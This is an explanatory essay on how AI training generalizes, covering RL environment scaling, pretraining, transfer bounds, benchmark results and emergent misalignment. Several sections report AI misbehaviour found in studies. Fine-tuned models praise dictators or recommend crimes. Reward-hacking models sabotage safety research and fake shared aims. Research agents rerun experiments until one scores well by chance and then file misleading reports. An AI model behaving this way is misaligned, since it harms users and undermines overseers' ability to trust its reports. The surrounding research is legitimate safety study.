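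The team trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the unseen environments when they had trained on more environments. Each environment supplies unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of environments, not the number of problems. The pigeons that kept practising with eight pictures provide the same kind of evidence.

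Zeng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on all 400 environments. The model had already received more than 20,000 processor-hours of RL on 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. Another 1,100 processor-hours on the new environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. A copy trained for 3,600 more processor-hours on the original problems gained 0.49 points. The copy is a good active control, but variety may not explain the whole difference, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, which Zeng's team found improved learning by itself.

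Other teams have used far more environments. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers collections of 191 to more than 45,000 environments, the largest built from about 10,000 software projects. With training on that largest collection, scores on a test of fixing real software rose with the logarithm of the amount of training. A forecaster who extends such a trend would predict that each tenfold increase in training raises the score by the same amount.

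Diminishing returns can be hard to detect over a short range. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments and found a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The researchers suggest that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of environments, the second gain would be about 31 percent of the first, so the result is not evidence that returns diminished any faster than that.

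The number of environments is also a poor measure of variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) automatically joined environments whenever one's output could serve as another's input, so a model might have to sort a list and then use the result in a second problem. Training on combinations of 50 basic environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) got better results on mathematics from 20,000 artificial coding problems in four environments than from 25,000 real contest problems. The two sets differed in more than variety, though, so this is weaker evidence than the RLVE comparison.

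More variety does not always help. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 image-based environments for *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. When they trained on more of these environments with the same total computation, performance fluctuated instead of rising steadily. They also compared one model trained on a mixture of environments with separate models trained on one environment each. The separate models averaged 48.4, while the mixed model averaged 43.2. When text replaced the images, the drop was smaller, from 70.4 to 69.5.

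Zhu and colleagues traced part of the loss to tasks that pull the weights in opposing directions. They chose 30 environments that covered all 72 of the main abilities they had identified, while avoiding overlap and conflict. Training on these 30 could work better than training on all 200. With a fixed computing budget, each added environment also leaves less practice for the others, so a developer with more computation might see a smaller loss.

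### How pretraining affects later gains

The quality of a pretrained model affects how much RL can add to it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because they could control everything the models learned. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their results fit the formula

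$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

*R* is the share of puzzles the model solves, *L* is its prediction error after pretraining, and *C* is the computation spent on RL, relative to a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL computation raises *R* by *g*, which grows with the number of weights *N* and, more strongly, with the amount of pretraining data *T*. So models with better pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data improved faster during RL.

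At the largest amount of RL computation, ranking the models by pretraining error gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by puzzle score (a correlation of 0.99 in absolute value). As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5 percent to 32 percent for a model with 20 million weights. A 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern at 14 stages of pretraining.

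This is evidence that earlier training can speed up later learning, but both were always in the same field. The chess models learned from chess games before they solved chess puzzles, and the language model read mathematics before it practised it. The experiment also varied the amount of pretraining data but not its variety. The results give forecasters good reason to expect better-pretrained models to gain more from RL in familiar fields, but little guidance on fields that pretraining hardly covers.

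### The many-task bound

Learning theory offers a reason why more training tasks should help with new ones. Suppose a learner chooses among *K* general approaches to a family of tasks, and trains on *n* tasks drawn independently at random from that family. For an approach *A*, let *ê*(*A*) be its average error on the training tasks, measured on fresh examples, and *e*(*A*) its expected error on a new task from the same family. Errors run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every approach satisfies

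$$e(A) \le \hat{e}(A) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

An approach that works well on many training tasks will probably work nearly as well on new ones, and the possible gap shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With a million approaches and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 29 percentage points after 100 tasks, 9 after 1,000 and 3 after 10,000. In 2000, Jonathan Baxter proved more general results that also account for having a limited number of examples of each task.

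The bound limits the gap between the error on training tasks and the error on new ones, so the error on new tasks falls only if the learner still does well on the training tasks. A large language model can also represent so many approaches that the formula gives no useful number for it. The general shape of the result is still useful, as is its condition that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

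If the new tasks come from a different distribution, the bound needs another term:

$$e_{\text{new}}(A) \le \hat{e}(A) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} + d$$

Here *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Since *d* does not depend on *n*, training on more tasks from the old distribution does not reduce it. A learner may still do well on the new tasks, but the theory no longer gives reason to expect it.

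The RLVE test met the condition because Zeng and colleagues picked the 50 test environments at random from their own collection. *Divergent Paths* (2026) shows what can happen when a test does not meet it. The study trained a program to judge from a record of an AI agent's actions whether the agent would succeed. The program's score was how often it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. Training it on records from two language models instead of one raised its average score on an unfamiliar model from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the 0.86 it got on familiar models. But on unfamiliar benchmarks it did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many other benchmarks it had trained on.

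Something similar could happen with environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks that follow the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. The first two may do little for an agent facing unfamiliar rules. The bound also assumes independent tasks, so 45,000 environments built from 10,000 software projects should count as fewer than 45,000 independent tasks.

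The condition matters for any forecast that relies on breadth, including the argument about RL made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because developers tend to choose training tasks that a program can grade, rather than choosing at random. Suppose again that office work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and that a developer picks 250 at random, trains a model on 200 of them and finds that it can do 45 of the other 50. A forecaster can then conclude, without any theory of how transfer works, that the model can do roughly 79 to 96 percent of the untrained kinds.

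Now suppose the 250 were the only kinds of task that a program could grade, and the model again does 45 of the 50 it has not trained on. The result suggests that it can do about 225 of the 250, but the test included none of the other 750. The model might be able to do all of those or none, so its success rate across office work could be anywhere from about 22 to 98 percent. Here *d* is 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if the developer trained on every kind of task that a program can grade.

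## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour broadly

Narrow training has mostly had small or unreliable effects on other abilities, but it can greatly change how a model behaves. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

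Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developers and users. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6 percent figure is a better guide to how far the effect spreads, because Betley's team picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers.

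### The same code for a different reason

The experiment had two controls, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests again. One copy of the model learned to answer the same requests with secure code. Another learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither copy became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is especially informative because the flawed code was the same but implied a different intention.

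However, Dubiński and colleagues found that some models that gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions did give them when the prompt resembled the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. The reworded prompts mentioned teaching materials in the first two rows and asked for the answer in a code template in the others.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling the training |
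|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.4% |

The teaching control produced bad behaviour much less often in GPT-4o, at a rate of 0.3 percent with the reworded prompt. Mixing in harmless data mostly restricted the bad behaviour to certain contexts, so a test with ordinary questions could easily miss it.

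### A character the model already had

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model writes as. Pretraining text includes helpful experts, villains and people giving sarcastic advice, and a model learns to imitate all of them. Someone who secretly supplies flawed code is probably also willing to give other harmful advice, so training on such code makes the model more likely to write as that sort of character on any topic.

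A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the odds that the writer is malicious start at one to a million, and each flawed answer is twice as likely to come from a malicious writer as from a helpful one. After *n* answers,

$$\text{odds} = \frac{2^n}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

and the odds are about even after 20. If the user asked for flawed code to use in a class, a helpful writer is just as likely to supply it, and the odds don't change. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the example explains why the teaching control matters.

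Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect extended beyond code. Training on incorrect advice in any of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. RL that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A reward is a single number, with much less information than an example answer, so the model probably did not learn a whole new character from it.

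They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that respond to recognisable kinds of text. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. To test whether it caused the behaviour, they changed the model's activity *h* by adding a multiple of the feature's direction *v*:

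$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and a negative α reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. A later OpenAI paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified a feature that is linked to the usual helpful assistant and had weakened in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature brought the models' misalignment score below 1 percent.

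Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results when steering four open models. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated the relevant features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf provides more direct evidence that the character exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a Qwen model with 14 billion weights identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed the shared part of the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7 percent to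 zero. Removing a random part with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared part to the model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers.

This is good evidence of a cause, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked more than the spread. Removing the same activity after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. This model also gave at least as many misaligned answers after training on code for teaching as after training on the original insecure code, so the teaching control failed.

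*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. To test this, it suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, the effect would not require that damage.

### Repair with a few examples

If fine-tuning mainly changes which existing character the model uses, a small amount of good data should change it back. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1 percent with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, although the original training was on code.

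The speed of repair may sometimes depend on the format of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repaired a Qwen model with only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. This makes fast repair weaker evidence for a change of character, though it does not refute the GPT-4o result, which involved a different model and different data.

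### Rewarding models for cheating

Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. A model can pass a programming test by exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

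In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the broad effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, told it about possible exploits, and rewarded it for passing. Misalignment rose when the model started cheating, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. In another condition, the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models also cheated, but they behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. As with the teaching control, the same behaviour had different effects depending on what it implied about the model's character.

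A model's statements about cheating are a poor guide to these effects. Jose and Stastny trained other copies on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults, and those copies produced approving statements about it. After RL, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents.

Results for reward hacking also vary. Wang and colleagues found that it increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment on their main test. Another group repeated the Anthropic work and found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

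### Where the effect is weak or absent

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and each of those 2 had more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

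In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training subject. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture and may have had less effect on it for that reason.

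They found no clear relationship with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they could not test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent effect. They used bad advice as well as code, and some of their smaller models changed considerably, so size alone is a poor predictor.

The changes were also uneven: Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception and almost zero for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Several related settings, or one setting whose effects depend on the question, would better fit that pattern. A single setting for good or bad character would not produce it by itself.

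### Dispositions and skills

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as honestly or recklessly, whereas a skill is the ability to do something well. GPT-4o already had the skill to write harmful advice before Betley's team fine-tuned it. The training changed its disposition, making it more likely to give such advice. This is close to elicitation, and to the way RL changes which strategies a model tends to use.

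A change in disposition can spread widely because many tasks depend on the same setting. In the calculation above, 20 examples were enough to favour one existing character over another. But if drafting a lease requires 500 facts about property law and a model knows only 300, making it more careful may help it use those 300 but won't teach it the other 200.

The tests may explain part of the contrast. One harmful suggestion can make an answer misaligned, while a good lease has to get many things right. It is also generally easier to make a model worse at everything than better. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because good behaviour can spread too. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), training models to admit mistakes also made them more willing to reveal hidden objectives in quite different situations. However, the researchers had given the models those objectives in their instructions,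 so the result may not hold for objectives learned in training.

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that narrow training can quickly change a model's conduct in many areas, but weak evidence that training on mathematics will soon make a model competent at law. Someone forecasting risks should therefore give it more weight than someone forecasting the range of jobs a model can do.

### The habit of checking one's work

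Some useful habits are partly dispositions and partly skills. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-14B base model on long solutions to an arithmetic game, in which the writer often checked a result or went back to try another approach. They trained another copy on varied mathematics problems whose solutions left out the long reasoning and kept only the final steps.

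| Test | Before | Game, with long reasoning | Mathematics, final steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 91.5% | 82.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 41.7% | 17.0% |
| Coding | 37.5% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 61.3% | 71.7% |

Training on the game improved mathematics more than training on the mathematics solutions did, so something in the long reasoning must have been useful outside the game. That could plausibly be checking, but the copy also learned to work at greater length. In a weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, training on the game raised the two mathematics scores by less than a point each. Ren and colleagues also found that training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, which is another change in disposition.

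The tendency to check seems to behave like a setting. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) increased or reduced two behaviours, backtracking and testing examples, by adding or subtracting one steering vector for each. But checking helps only if the model can recognise a mistake. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and starts checking every answer. If it finds and fixes half its errors, its score rises to 80 percent. If it knows little law and catches only one legal error in twenty, its score on legal questions rises to 62 percent. The model checks every answer in both cases, but the benefit depends mostly on how well it knows the subject.

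### Honesty and self-control in people

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal in classrooms, in games and at home. A child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another, and results on two different tests typically correlated at only about 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty consisted largely of separate habits tied to particular situations.

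A correlation of 0.2 between single tests does not rule out a general tendency. If every pair of tests correlates at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of another *k* at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If individual tests correlate at *r* = 0.2, average scores on two sets of ten tests should correlate at about 0.71. A child's general honesty could therefore be fairly predictable even though any one act is not. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found evidence of a modest general tendency.

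These figures describe how consistent children are, not the effect of teaching them to be honest. The n-back trials showed that two abilities can correlate strongly without training in one improving the other. A human counterpart to Betley's experiment would have people practise one kind of deception for weeks and then test their honesty in other situations, which would be hard to justify ethically.

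Researchers have tested more directly whether training improves self-control. In a typical study, people practise overriding a habit for a few weeks, for example by using their weaker hand for everyday tasks, and then take a different test of self-control. *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?* cites two meta-analyses that found small benefits, and reports that including its own results would have made those estimates even smaller. It attributes a much larger earlier estimate to publication bias. If self-control were a single trait that practice could easily strengthen, these studies should have found larger effects.

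## What tests of released models show

Most of these training experiments used small open models. Researchers did not control the training of the most capable models and can study them only from outside. But they can give people and released models the same problem and see which make better use of earlier experience.

### Lever puzzles for people and models

Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, gave four models a puzzle that people had tried in a 2018 study. A simulated room has seven levers and a locked door. Each attempt consists of moving two levers and then trying the door, and the solver has 30 attempts to find all three pairs that open it. In some rooms all three pairs start with the same lever, and in others they all end with the same lever. The positions and colours of the levers change from room to room, but this structure stays the same.

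Some of the people had already worked in rooms with the same structure. The models instead received the three solutions to another room before they started. The table shows the average number of attempts, and its model results are from text-only tests.

| Solver | No earlier room | Earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
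| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |

Only the people and Gemini improved more than chance would explain. But the models often needed fewer attempts than people from the start. Gemini did better in its first room than people did after an earlier one, and it always found all three solutions, while only 65 percent of people did at first.

People with earlier experience found their first solution after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. Earlier experience did not reliably help any model find its first solution sooner. But Gemini then needed 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3 to find the second solution, and DeepSeek also found the second solution faster. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people bring an abstract structure into a new room, while models have to connect it to particular levers before they can use it. The researchers call this difference qualitative.

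That conclusion is too strong, because knowing the structure is of little use before the first solution. It tells the solver that one lever is shared, but not which one. For a solver who tries pairs at random without repeating any, the average number of attempts needed to find one of *k* solutions among *N* pairs is

$$\frac{N+1}{k+1}$$

Seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, three of which open the door, so the first solution takes 10.75 attempts on average whether or not the solver knows the structure. After that, a solver who knows that the first lever is the shared one has 5 pairs left to consider instead of 10. Two of them work, so the next solution takes an average of 2 attempts instead of about 3.7. A perfectly logical solver who knows the structure would therefore show the same delay as the models.

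Real solvers can also see which levers move, so the structure may help them a little from the start. But much of the people's early gain probably came from having used the apparatus before, whereas the models had only read about it.

The models' results also depended heavily on the format. When images replaced the text, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 100 to 39 percent in rooms with a shared first lever, and from 67 to 10 percent in the others. All four models now have successors, so these scores are a poor guide to current ability.

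### Physics problems and long software tasks

Late-2026 models do best on hard problems with a definite answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of about $2.30. The physicists had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

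| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Removing web search made little difference to the models' results, even though some problems rely on formulas or notation from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Many contributors also created their problem by changing details of a calculation they had already published, so most of the transfer here is fairly near. One problem required a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation. When they had web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, rather like the German students who applied Latin grammar to Spanish.

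Chandra and colleagues think current agents are much weaker at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to an easier one when the original is too hard. They base this on their experience and did not measure it.

The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

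The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

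METR also tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Judgement is therefore improving too, from a lower starting point.

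AI models' long time horizons on METR's tasks do not carry over fully to work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from differences in how task length was measured, and Naam used extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements. Even so, a gap of that size is good evidence that models' success on self-contained software tasks overstates their success on messier ones.

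### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of 240 projects by professional freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

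When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to that standard. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the rise up to July came from better use of the models. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back to the agents, and the spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. A project's length did not predict well how difficult it was for AI, so a forecaster cannot simply apply METR's time horizons to freelance work.

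A pass-or-fail score can also exaggerate changes in ability. Suppose each project has ten parts, and the client accepts it only if all ten are good. An agent that gets each part right 69 percent of the time will complete 2.5 percent of the projects, while one that gets each part right 91.5 percent of the time will complete about 41 percent. The index would rise sixteenfold although success on each part had risen by only a third. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so it is hard to say whether models improved faster at physics or at animation.

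The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 percent for the two leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

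### Inventing a method and judging proposals

Epoch also tested whether models could do original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Their results were compared with a recent training method, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen the paper describing that method.

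Sol's improvement was 15 percent as large as the human method's, after adjusting for how slowly Sol's method ran, and it seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and their reports were misleading about the results.

Two newer models had probably read the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several poor results. Neither fully matched the original. Reading about a method apparently helps, but carrying it out is also difficult. The benefit of having read the paper is hard to isolate because the test covered only one research problem and the newer models were also more capable in general.

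Models have made even less visible progress at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

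With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so the drop since August is weak evidence that models have got worse at this task. But they have clearly not improved at it as they have at physics and programming.

Sayash Kapoor and two colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. This pattern is evidence against the strongest claim for narrow training, that getting good enough at mathematics and code is enough for everything else. It is compatible with a weaker version of that claim, because scores on freelance work and evaluation design have also risen.

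### Why benchmark scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor like the one psychologists find in people. Models with more weights tended to score higher on it. A general factor can appear without any transfer, so this finding does not establish that abilities support one another.

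Suppose that a model's legal ability depends only on its legal training and its mathematical ability only on its mathematical training. Developers who spend more on training usually buy more of both. Write the amount of training in each field as

$$L = T + a, \qquad M = T + b$$

where *T* reflects the developer's overall budget and *a* and *b* reflect independent choices about what to emphasise. The correlation between legal and mathematical ability across models is then

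$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

if *a* and *b* vary equally. When budgets vary four times as much as choices of emphasis, as measured by variance, the correlation is 0.8. Yet adding mathematics training to any one of these models would do nothing for its legal ability. Budget plays the same part here as selection does in comparisons of chess players with other people.

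The general factor does not rule out transfer either. All 12 tests require a model to understand a question and answer in the right format, and an improvement in either skill would raise every score. A better test would compare models that had equal training budgets but different mixes of subjects. If mathematics transfers to law, models trained on more mathematics should be better at law than their legal training would predict. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on commercial models because developers do not disclose how much of each subject is in the training data.

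### Predicting success from a task's demands

A forecaster may be able to predict how a model will do on a new task without knowing how it was trained. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method called ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which a team published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers rate each task's demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. They then test a model on many rated tasks to find the demand levels at which it begins to fail, and use those levels to predict whether it will succeed on tasks outside the original set.

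As a simplified example, suppose a model can usually handle tasks rated up to 4 for reasoning and 2 for specialist knowledge. It should be able to solve a logic puzzle rated 3 for reasoning and 0 for knowledge, but not a tax question rated 2 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge, even though the tax question takes less reasoning. An average benchmark score would not show this difference.

The team reports that the predictions are accurate, and that many benchmarks test abilities other than those they are meant to test. The method also explains a long dispute over whether language models can reason. The two sides had used tests with very different reasoning demands, so a model could pass one side's tests and fail the other's.

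ADeLe resembles Singley and Anderson's counts of shared rules because in both, the analyst analyzes a task before seeing how the learner does on it. But 18 broad ratings are much cruder than a list of rules for using a text editor. Two tasks could have the same rating for specialist knowledge even if one requires tax law and the other organic chemistry.

The predictions also do not depend on how a model acquired its abilities. An "unseen" task is one the researchers left out when they built the profile, but the model may have practised thousands like it in training. The unusualness rating offers a partial check. If a model does much worse on unusual tasks than on familiar ones that are otherwise equally demanding, it probably relies on having seen similar tasks before.

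### Wide coverage or wide transfer

A model can be good at many tasks either because it was trained on all of them or because training on some improved its performance on the rest. Tests of released models can rarely separate these explanations, because commercial developers do not publish the mix of data they train on. When Fable 5.2 completes an architecture project, for example, Anthropic may have trained it on hundreds of similar projects or on none. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark, as schools coach pupils for the SAT.

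Fast progress on one task is not enough to show whether transfer caused it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. The improvement could be transfer from better planning elsewhere, or it could come from practice on this game or similar ones, or from the many guides players have written.

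The rise in the Remote Labor Index is harder to attribute to coverage because the projects span 23 fields, though a large developer can afford to hire specialists in all of them. If coverage is responsible, the gains should be concentrated in fields where the developer bought training data, whereas transfer should also improve fields with no new data. For example, if success rose by 40 points in trained fields and 5 in untrained ones, transfer would be a minor cause, but if it rose by 30 points in both, transfer would be the main one. A developer could check this with records it already has.

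A model that makes a new discovery cannot have read the answer, which would be the simplest form of coverage. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But developers train models heavily on mathematics, so a new theorem is evidence of great ability within a trained field and only weak evidence of transfer to distant ones.

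The historical ciphers solved in autumn 2026 are a better test, because few developers would have built training for them. In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, AFP reported in October that the engineer Carter Church had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. People had long failed to solve many of these ciphers, and solving most of a list compiled beforehand is more convincing than solving a few selected examples.

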